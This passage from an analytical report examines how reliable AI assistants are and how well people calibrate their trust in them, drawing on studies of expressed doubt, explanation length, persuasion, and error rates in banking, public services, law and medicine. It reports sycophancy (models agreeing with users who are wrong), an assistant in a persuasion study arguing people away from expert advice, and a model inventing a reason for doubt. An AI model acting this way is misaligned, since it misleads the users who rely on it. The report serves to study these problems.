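Small chances of failure add up when a task has many steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete 90% of ten-step tasks but only 61% of fifty-step ones. On the same assumption, an agent that completes half of its hour-long tasks would complete 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes. So the length of task an agent can complete half the time is a poor guide to what a bank can safely give it.

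This arithmetic assumes that each step fails independently. Real agents can notice and correct a mistake, which makes the estimate too pessimistic, but they can also carry one wrong assumption through the whole task. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities in this way, and cite evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. A bank that uses a second copy of its agent to check the first may therefore catch far fewer errors than the multiplication suggests.

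How much inconsistency a company can accept depends on whether a person sees the result before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. It may be useful as a coding assistant, because a programmer reviews its code. If the same agent handles refunds unattended, every failure reaches a customer.

Agents with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. The study then looked for the rule for sending cases to a clinician that required the least clinician review while bringing the combined accuracy of agent and clinician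 to at least 76%. On their own, the systems using GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time. To reach the target, clinicians would have to review 392 of every 1,000 audits with GPT-5.4 and 296 with Sonnet 5.

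## Do people trust models to the right degree?

In the patient-record audits, a rule selected the cases for a clinician to review. Bank customers and most bank staff have no such rule when they use an AI assistant. They read an answer and decide, based on their impression of it, whether to act on it or check it. To find out how well they do this, researchers have to measure more than how often people follow the advice.

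### Why agreement proves little

In the usual experiment, a person answers a question, sees the model's advice and then answers again. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. The first answer shows what the person would have done alone, so researchers can tell whether the advice corrected a mistake or caused one.

Suppose two clerks each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about customers' accounts. On their own, each clerk gets 70 right, and the assistant gets 80. The table shows how often each clerk then switches to the assistant's answer (the figures are invented).

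| First answer and advice | Questions | Switches by the discerning clerk | Switches by the suggestible clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Clerk wrong, assistant right | 24 | 24 | 10 |
| Clerk right, assistant wrong | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Each clerk switched to the assistant's answer in 24 of her 38 disagreements with it, so both end up agreeing with it on 86 questions. But the discerning clerk now has 94 right answers, while the suggestible clerk has 66, four fewer than she had without help. To tell the clerks apart, researchers have to look separately at the 24 questions where the assistant could correct the clerk and the 14 where it could mislead her.

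People can also agree with a model without relying on it. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult medical questions. One group never saw the AI system's answers but still matched them 58% of the time. An agreement rate is therefore informative about reliance only when compared with how often people would have agreed without seeing the model's answers.

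In the usual design, participants commit to an answer before they see advice, so they may treat it differently from people who ask because they have no idea, as many chatbot users do. Also, 20 of the 22 studies in the review tested novices, so their results may not apply to specialists.

### What readers take from an explanation

A model's internal probabilities contain some information about which of its answers are wrong, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024; later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*) measured how much of that information reaches the reader.

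The researchers took each model's confidence from its token probabilities. They then showed people the model's answer with an explanation, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. Each of the 301 participants judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, using the AUROC measure described earlier, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

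| | Model's confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers did only slightly better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues call the difference between the two columns the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that readers' confidence was further from the models' accuracy than the models' own confidence was. On the exam questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated the models' accuracy.

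The choice of questions may exaggerate that overconfidence. The researchers picked questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who judged a model by its usual performance would have overestimated it here. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations' length and their opening words, which were "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones had a median of 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and the expression of confidence, in about nine words. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC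 was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

Readers did respond to the expressions of confidence, so matching the wording to the model's internal confidence might close the gaps. When the researchers kept only the ratings where the two already matched, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability, both gaps were smaller. UC Irvine (2025) quotes Steyvers as saying that developers could train models to give explanations of this kind, though the experiment only simulated the effect by selecting from existing ratings.

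Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not lead people to better answers. After rating each of the model's exam answers, participants chose their own, and 82% of the time they chose the same answer as the model. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know a better one. A bank customer who recognises a doubtful answer can call the bank, so wording that matches the model's confidence may help her more than it helped the participants.

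How developers get a model to express doubt also matters, because instructing it to sound unsure can make it invent reasons for doubt. On an exam question about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity. When instructed to sound unsure, it added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

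### Expressions of doubt

Small differences in an answer's wording can have large effects on how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". They relied on it 68% of the time when it opened with "I would answer it's", which makes no claim to confidence, so people may take an answer that expresses no doubt as a fairly confident one. The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

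Kim and colleagues tested how expressions of doubt in AI answers affect the accuracy of people's decisions. The AI answers to their yes-or-no medical questions came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that exactly half of the AI answers were correct. In two of the groups, half of the AI answers opened with doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). All participants could search the internet.

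| | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI system | 58.4% | 74.2% | 1.57 |
| AI system, no doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 2.13 |
| AI system, general doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 2.03 |
| AI system, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.10 |

First-person doubt ("I'm not sure") raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. The improvement with general doubt ("it's not clear") was small enough to be due to chance. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant either, so these results don't establish that first-person doubt works better.

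People without the AI system did best and took the least time. When the system was wrong, only 33% of people who saw its answers with no expression of doubt answered correctly, compared with 65% of people who didn't see its answers. When it was right, seeing its answers raised accuracy from 78% to 89%. If these percentages held for a more accurate system, it would need to be right more than about 75% of the time to improve people's overall accuracy.

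The researchers had added the doubt at random, so it was unrelated to whether an answer was right. In the first-person group, doubt raised participants' accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions the system got wrong and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% on those it got right. The 8.4-point gain outweighs the 3-point loss only if the system is right less than about 74% of the time. Random doubt helped because the system was wrong so often. With a more accurate system, doubt would have to fall mostly on wrong answers to help.

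Some of the benefit seems to have come from general suspicion of the system. Even when the system gave a wrong answer without expressing doubt, people in the first-person group answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw any doubt. The first-person group also reported less desire to use the system, averaging 2.9 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 in the other group. A company whose model expresses doubt could therefore improve its customers' decisions but make its product less popular.

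### Fluency, agreement and warmth

A person who can explain a bank charge clearly and at length usually knows about bank charges, so listeners have good reason to treat a fluent explanation as a sign of knowledge. A model's wrong answers can be just as fluent, so readers who judge it the same way will trust it more than its accuracy justifies, as they did in the experiments with longer explanations.

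Readers can also miss what a fluent text leaves out. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 306 people to rate translations shown next to the original texts. A language model had written some of the translations to be easy to read, and the researchers had revised others to keep more of the original content. Participants rated the more faithful translations higher for simple stories, but there was no reliable difference for difficult literary and philosophical prose. They gave only an overall rating, so some may have noticed the losses and still preferred the easier text. Similarly, a customer most needs a summary of a loan agreement when the agreement is hard to read, but that may also be when she is least able to see what the summary leaves out.

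Agreement is another sign of reliability that a model can give too easily. In the clerks' example, the clerk and the assistant agreed from the start on 62 questions and were right on 56 of them, or 90%. Their agreement was good evidence because each had reached an answer independently. If the assistant had endorsed whatever the clerk suggested, they would have agreed on all 100 questions and been right on only 70. A clerk who writes "this customer can close the account free of charge, right?" may get this automatic agreement without knowing it. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with the user.

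*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models sometimes agree with users who are wrong, and that people examine an AI system's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Together, these tendencies make a user's own mistakes the least likely to be caught. Human-like errors pose the same danger, but here the model gets the mistake from the user during the conversation.

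*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested whether a friendly manner has a similar effect, using 407 participants in the UK. Participants read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for risks, and participants decided whether to approve the budget. They then chatted with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. After the chat, they decided again.

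The assistant used the same arguments with everyone. With some participants it was warm, adding greetings, praise and emojis, and with some it personalised the arguments by drawing comparisons with their work or hobbies. The researchers measured persuasion by how far people's confidence in the experts fell on a scale from 0 to 100. Warmth alone and personalisation alone each reduced the assistant's persuasive effect by about 7 points, but with both, the assistant was about as persuasive as the plain version. Personalised answers were about 21 words longer, and both changes made the answers easier to read, so the researchers can't fully separate the effects of warmth and personalisation from those of length and readability.

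Neither change detectably affected what people decided. Of those who had first approved the budget, 54% to 60% rejected it after the chat, depending on the version of the assistant. Only 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it. A bank that removed emojis from its assistant could therefore still have customers who follow it against expert advice.

The study doesn't show that people trust an AI assistant more than experts. The assistant always spoke last and answered questions, while the experts could not reply. The city was fictional, nobody lost anything by choosing badly, and the researchers had designed the problem to have no right answer. The results show that the assistant influenced people, but not whether they relied on it appropriately.

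Training a model to be warm may do more harm by making its answers worse than by changing how people react to its tone. Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Yazan and colleagues, found that training language models to use warm language can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

### Using a model without trusting it

People sometimes rely on AI they don't trust, so a bank that warns customers that its assistant makes mistakes may not reduce overreliance. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) describes students for whom such a warning would probably not work. The researchers interviewed eight graduate students in computer science, who compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI.

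The students considered teaching assistants more knowledgeable but often avoided them because they feared looking incompetent or didn't want to be a bother. The students thought AI made mistakes but used it because it was always available and wouldn't judge them. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". A bank customer who is embarrassed about her debts could have the same reason to ask an AI assistant instead of a clerk.

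Eight interviews can't show how common this is, and the students described their own habits, which the researchers did not observe. Their reliance may sometimes be reasonable. A student who expects errors and checks the answers can learn more from a flawed source than from an expert she never asks. But at 2 a.m. she may have no one to check with. For such users, a less intimidating way to reach a person might help more than another warning.

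Yazan and colleagues found a related split in their larger sample. People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly trusted the assistant's competence less but followed its advice more. They may have overrated their ability to judge its arguments. Since participants rated their own knowledge, the result could also reflect confidence rather than knowledge.

People seem to become more cautious when an AI system takes over more of a decision. Park and colleagues gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with advice from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because going shows care, and another recommended it because going would be good for their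 reputation. The third recommended staying at home, because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself.

When participants chose whom they would ask for advice, 40% of choices went to the adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision. The adviser that shared both their reasons and their decision got 31%, and the one that shared only their decision got 29%. So people don't always prefer an adviser that agrees with them, which is encouraging given the danger of sycophancy. But the researchers inferred each participant's decision from the questionnaire rather than asking what they would do, so some participants who chose the first adviser may have agreed with its recommendation.

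Participants then chose one of the advisers, or none, for new tasks such as replying to an apology, dividing a charitable donation or screening job applicants. They chose none 12% of the time when deciding whom to consult, 27% when deciding who should draft a message for them to review, and 38% when deciding who should act for them. They no longer preferred the adviser that shared their reasons but reached the opposite decision, and no adviser was consistently the favourite.

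The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both used the same six tasks, while the drafting tasks were different. It shows that people distinguish between taking advice and handing over control. But participants were willing to let an adviser act in 62% of cases, after seeing only its replies to eight unrelated dilemmas. Nobody handed over a real task, and people might be more careful if a real job applicant were waiting for an answer. The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study measures preferences, not whether people relied on the better adviser.

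### What the remedies cost

Attempts to improve how people rely on AI have had mixed results. In Raees and Papangelis's review, seven studies reported a positive effect, five reported a negative effect and six reported no explicit effect. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends that designers have models express doubt in the first person, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and that companies should test them with their own users.

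Answers that express doubt take users little extra time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 11 seconds longer on an answer with first-person doubt and 23 seconds longer on one with general doubt, though the 11-second difference could be due to chance. The customer in the savings example valued 15 minutes at $5, so 11 seconds would be worth about 6 cents to her.

Unnecessary doubt is also more acceptable for her than the 74% figure suggests, because rejecting a wrong answer saves her 39 times as much as rejecting a right one costs. If first-person doubt changed her behaviour as much as it changed that of Kim and colleagues' participants, and she called the bank whenever she rejected an answer, even doubt placed at random would save her more than it cost until the assistant was right nearly 99% of the time. This estimate is optimistic, because participants saw only four doubtful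 answers each. A customer who sees "I'm not sure" every week, usually before a right answer, may learn to ignore it.

Links to sources help by making answers quicker to check. If the assistant links to the account's terms and the customer can read the relevant part in three minutes, a check costs her $1 instead of $5. Checking is then worthwhile unless the answer is more than 99.5% likely to be right, up from 97.5%. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers and increased appropriate reliance on right ones. It also found that people took contradictions in an explanation as a sign that the answer might be unreliable.

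Sources can correct a mistake only if they contain the right information and people read them. In Kim and colleagues' study, participants clicked a link in 31% to 35% of their visits to an AI answer, but reported using the linked sources for 64% to 72% of answers. One participant assumed an answer was right if a link's title matched it. A link to an outdated list of fees could make a wrong answer look better supported. The translation experiment suggests that even readers who have the right document may miss what the AI text has left out.

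A company can also make people think before they accept an answer, for example by requiring their own answer first. Kim and colleagues cite *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which reports that such measures can reduce overreliance. They also cite work by Prabhudesai and colleagues, in which seeing a chart of an AI system's uncertainty made people slow down and think more analytically about house prices.

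Forced checking takes time on every question, including those the assistant gets right. If clerks have to work out each answer themselves first, the bank loses much of the time it hoped to save, but it learns where the clerk and the assistant disagree. In the clerks' example, looking up only the 38 disagreements would leave six wrong answers in 100, compared with 20 if the clerk always accepted the assistant's answer. Those checks would cost $190 at $5 each, and the clerk would also spend time on the first answers. Avoiding the 14 errors would save the bank $2,800 if each error costs $200, but only $140 if each costs $10.

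## How reliable are models in the work people already give them?

Companies, governments, law firms and clinics already use AI models, so researchers can study how often the models are wrong in real work or in tests that closely resemble it. Besides the error rate, users need to know how much harm the errors do and whether the person reading the answer could have noticed them.

### Customer service

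A company that runs a service assistant can compare thousands of its answers with what happened next, while outsiders mostly have to rely on simulations. In the airline benchmark described earlier, GPT-5.5 completed about 80% of the tasks, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all models. A customer can see a wrong charge on her card statement, but if the agent wrongly refuses her a refund, she probably won't find out unless she knows the airline's policy.

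The UK Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots of an assistant for the government's website, held over 18 months. More than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about taxes, benefits, visas and other services. They averaged fewer than three questions each, too few for most users to learn where the assistant goes wrong.

### Financial advice

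*Can you trust AI?*, published by the UK consumer organisation Which? in November 2025, tested popular AI tools on everyday questions about money, travel and consumer rights. Perplexity got the highest overall score. TechRound reports that some of the others scored 69% (Gemini), 68% (Copilot), 64% (ChatGPT) and 55% (Meta AI). The scores measure overall quality, so ChatGPT's 64% doesn't mean that 36% of its answers were wrong. ChatGPT came second from bottom, although almost half of the AI users in Which?'s survey used it.

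One question deliberately misstated the amount UK savers can put into ISAs, accounts whose returns are tax-free, as £25,000 a year instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct the figure, and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules. A saver who believed the wrong figure could have found the real limit on an official website in a minute, but would have had no reason to look because the answer matched what they already believed.

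This mistake would probably not cost her much. If she paid in the extra £5,000, earned 4% on it and owed 20% tax on the interest, she would lose about £40 a year, plus the time spent sorting it out with the tax office. The other errors Which? found vary in how much harm they could do. ChatGPT answered that travel insurance was compulsory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries, which is true only for travellers who need a visa. Someone who believed this would have bought insurance she might have wanted anyway. Copilot answered that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if their flight is cancelled or delayed. Someone who walked away from a delayed flight because of that answer could lose both the flight and the fare.

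A customer can look up the answers to all these questions. But whether she should pay off a mortgage early or save more for retirement depends on circumstances she may not think to mention, and she may not learn for years whether the advice was good. Which?'s test also provides little evidence about a bank's own assistant, which can read the terms of her account but may be limited to a few subjects.

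### Public and civic information

The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, has run the largest of these tests. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), its researchers and their partners collected 2,781 pages from the UK government's website and had a language model write questions and answers based on them. They modelled the style of the questions on posts from forums such as Reddit to make them sound natural. News reports usually cite the full set of more than 22,000 questions, but the results come from 7,355 of them, and the four ChatGPT models answered only 500.

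Another program split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the facts in the reference answer. Suppose the reference contains eight facts, and a model makes 12 claims, six of which the reference supports. Half of the model's claims are supported, which is its precision, P. It has covered six of the eight facts, or 75%, which is its recall, R. The answer's score is

2 × P × R / (P + R) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6.

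The table gives the results for five of the 11 models.

| | Average score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% |

ChatGPT 5.2 has the best median of the five but only the fourth-best average, because some of its answers scored very badly. Its median and average are roughly what they would be if 85% of its answers scored 0.95 and the rest scored zero. On the same assumption, only about 5% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers scored zero. A typical answer from ChatGPT 5.2 was slightly better than one from Claude 4.5 Haiku, but its users seem to have run a greater risk of getting a useless answer.

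Some of those failures may be faults in the test. A language model wrote the reference answers, and people checked a sample of only 100. The marking also looks generous. Claude 4.5 Haiku made about 17 more claims per answer than the reference contained. If a reference has ten facts, a score of 0.87 means they supported at least 21 of the model's 27 claims, which is hard to believe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also under test, judged the claims and may have accepted some that the reference didn't contain.

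The Open Data Institute also reports that making models say less sometimes led to more mistakes. When the researchers showed the models three examples of good answers, six gave shorter answers, and five of those scored lower. Four of the five models whose answers became longer scored higher. The shorter answers didn't necessarily contain more falsehoods, since an answer also loses marks for each fact it leaves out.

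The models hardly ever declined to answer. The program used to detect refusals mistakenly flagged about 0.7% of ordinary answers, so only Kimi K2's refusal rate was clearly above zero. The institute concludes that, for questions like these, giving no advice is better than giving bad advice.

Two examples in Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* show how a wrong answer could harm someone. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly answered that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order. A parent who believed this might pay a lawyer unnecessarily, but the lawyer would probably correct the mistake. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B gave the wrong rules for Guardian's Allowance, a benefit for people raising a child whose parents have died. Someone who wrongly concluded that she didn't qualify would not apply, and nothing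 would later reveal the error.

The institute's test put each question to each model only once under each set of instructions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and judged the answers on factual accuracy, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The chatbots were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. Asking five chatbots on that schedule would produce about 7,700 answers.

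Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about sensitive subjects such as asylum. The wrong answers were often out of date. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, which the government had raised to £9.95 in June 2025. Several chatbots also gave one rule for the whole UK where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules.

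A wrong figure can look well researched. Full Fact asked how many migrants had arrived in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August, Gemini answered 12,210, which it got by subtracting July's 2,316 arrivals from the 14,526 recorded up to 1 August. The subtraction is right, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. A reader would see an exact number and couldn't tell that Gemini had calculated it instead of finding it in the official statistics.

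Asking the same question again would reveal some of these mistakes. Full Fact asked chatbots on different days when England last won a major football trophy. Several answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. Full Fact's head, Chris Morris, told reporters that the answers sounded equally confident whether or not they were right.

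Chatbots seem to do worse on news. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) describes a study in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Germany's DW, one of the broadcasters, found significant problems in 53% of the answers to its questions and problems with accuracy in 29%, the figure closer to an error rate.

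A later study by the startup Forum AI, covered in The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections. Forum AI used its own AI model to grade the answers, so its figures need independent confirmation. It also reported that errors were most likely in the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations. Length could explain part of this, since longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong.

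### Law

In its October 2025 *VLAIR* study, the testing company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three specialised legal products and a group of lawyers who researched the answers in the traditional way. Alexi, one of the vendors, reports 80% accuracy for its own product and 71% for the lawyers. According to LawSites' *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), all four AI products scored within four points of each other overall, so the specialised tools had little or no advantage over ChatGPT. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that none of the market leaders took part.

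*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, 2025) found that tools from the market leaders, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. People still often quote the study, but its testing dates from 2024, and LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) criticises those who use it against today's products.

Newer research shows that reliability also depends heavily on the system around the model. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a body of law and then have a model answer from what they find. The researchers built the systems themselves from two search methods and four models. They asked 149 questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code. On the GDPR questions,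 20% of GPT-5's answers contained at least one hallucinated claim when the system searched by keywords, and 36% when it searched by meaning. A company therefore can't judge such a product by which model it uses alone.

With keyword search, only 1.5% of GPT-5's claims about the GDPR were hallucinated, but its average answer contained about 18 claims. If errors occur independently, an answer of that length has a 24% chance (1 − 0.985¹⁸) of containing at least one, close to the 20% that Das and colleagues found. A lawyer who relies on the whole answer therefore faces a much higher risk of error than the 1.5% rate per claim.

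The study's best result, 8% of answers for GPT-5 on the civil code, is doubtful. That figure should include both claims that the law contradicts and claims that it doesn't support, but the paper's stricter measure, which counts only contradicted claims, gives 17%. The second figure should be no larger than the first, so the two measures must rest on different comparisons.

Das and colleagues also found high error rates on questions with a false premise, the same kind of question as the one about the £25,000 ISA allowance. Questions written from a legal expert's viewpoint generally led to fewer hallucinations than those written from a citizen's. People without legal expertise may therefore be more likely to get a wrong answer, and they are also less able to spot one.

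Errors in an AI tool's work can end up in court when nobody checks it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases. It held 2,334 when Robert (2026) interviewed him in November 2026 for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Charlotin generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the count leaves out invented citations that no judge noticed. Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK by the end of October in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*.

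The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. Part of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases, because the latest quarters are probably incomplete. His database listed 1,522 cases in late May, but his later figures show about 1,700 from before the end of that month, so he must have found roughly 170 of them afterwards.

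Better models may not be the whole explanation either. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. Charlotin could still be right about the tools, because a product that looks cases up can improve even if the model's memory for them doesn't. People may also have become more careful. Suppose AI tools put an invented case into 2% of draft filings. If half of users look up every case, 1% of filings will reach the court with a fake, compared with 0.2% if 90% of users do.

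Looking up a case takes little time, and *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing it. Checking whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read the case. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) asked AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis about the insanity defence in Missouri. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a real case, but the case did not support it.

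Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors from US cases. Of these, 53% were invented citations, 26% were wrong descriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Wrong descriptions may be undercounted, since judges can miss them more easily than invented cases. In 60% of the US cases, people were representing themselves. They can look up a case as easily as a lawyer can, but they are less likely to know whether it helps them.

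### Medicine

A medical exam question contains all the relevant facts, but a patient who uses a chatbot has to decide which symptoms to mention and what to make of the reply. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) tested how much difference this makes. The 1,298 participants, all in the UK, read descriptions of medical situations and were asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked.

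Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using them. Participants often left out necessary details or didn't pick out the right suggestion from the reply. The participants were acting out a situation rather than actually ill, and newer models' questions may be better. But a high exam score is evidently a poor guide to how well a patient will do with a chatbot.

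Patients also have difficulty noticing wrong answers. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, people who saw an AI system's answers to medical questions did worse than people who could only search the internet, because so many accepted the system's mistakes.

Results are better when a clinician uses the model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Kenya run by Penda Health, which carried out the study with OpenAI. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that read their notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes, but they still made every decision. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians with the tool. There was no clear difference between the groups in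 whether patients said they felt better.

Even so, a model may save clinicians less work than its accuracy suggests, because they may still have to review many cases, as in the patient-record audits described earlier.

### What makes reliance workable

These error rates can't be ranked because the studies used different questions and different definitions of an error. The table instead roughly compares the applications by what typically happens after the model makes a mistake.

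| | Is a check cheap? | Can someone undo the error? | Is the scope narrow? | Who takes over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's service assistant | For the company | Usually, if someone notices | Yes | Staff |
| General chatbot on money | For limits and rates | Small errors only | No | Nobody, unless the user finds an adviser |
| General chatbot on public services | Yes, on the official website | Not always, for example after a missed benefit | No | Nobody, unless the user contacts the office |
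| Legal research tool | For whether a case exists, less so for what it decided | Yes, until the filing goes to court | Fairly | The lawyer, if there is one |
| Chatbot advising a patient | Rarely | Not if it delays urgent care | No | A doctor, if the patient goes to one |
| Tool advising a clinician | Often, against the clinician's own findings | Yes, before treatment starts | Fairly | The clinician |

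The court cases show that a quick check helps only if somebody makes it. Checking would have taken a minute for the saver with the wrong ISA allowance, and for anyone who filed an invented case. A deployer can help by building the check into the product, for example by having software look up every citation before the user sees the answer.

Making an error reversible can help the user more than making the model slightly better. In the savings example, the customer needed more than a 97.5% chance of a right answer because a mistake would cost her $200. Suppose the bank let customers reopen an account within two weeks for a $10 fee. If she were sure to notice the mistake in time, it would cost her only $10, and she could act on any answer that was more than 50% likely to be right (1 − 5/10). This doesn't work for errors like the one about Guardian's Allowance, because a person who never applies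 sees no sign of the mistake.

A narrow scope makes testing more informative. A bank can list most of the questions customers ask about overdrafts and check its assistant's answers against its own terms, but nobody can do that for everything people ask ChatGPT. A narrow assistant also has to assume less about its users. Several of the mistakes Full Fact found came from applying one country's rules to the whole UK, but a local council's assistant would rarely have to guess where its users live.

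The medical studies suggest that a model's usefulness depends heavily on whether the person using it knows enough to disagree with it. GPT-4o didn't help members of the public who consulted it on their own, but it seems to have helped clinicians make fewer mistakes. The clinicians had examined the patient and could ignore a bad warning, while the members of the public had little besides the model's answer. The two studies differ in many other ways, including the model's task, so the comparison is only suggestive.

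In 2022, Dickson doubted that anyone could trust language models as open-ended customer service agents or banking advisers. Models have done better at customer service than he expected, but their results don't refute him. GPT-5.5's results on the airline benchmark suggest that a company could give it many routine requests. But an airline desk with a written policy isn't open-ended, and even there the agent failed on some tasks that a customer would expect any clerk to handle.

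There is less evidence on banking advice, and it supports him more. General chatbots correctly answer many factual questions about money, but two of the most popular ones accepted a false ISA allowance that a human adviser should have caught. None of these studies tracked whether customers who took a model's personal financial advice ended up better or worse off. A bank could meet all four conditions for a question about an overdraft fee. But if a customer asks whether to cash in her pension, there is no easy way to check the answer, she may not be able to reverse the decision, and the right choice depends on the rest of her life.

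## What must companies show before people are asked to rely on a model?

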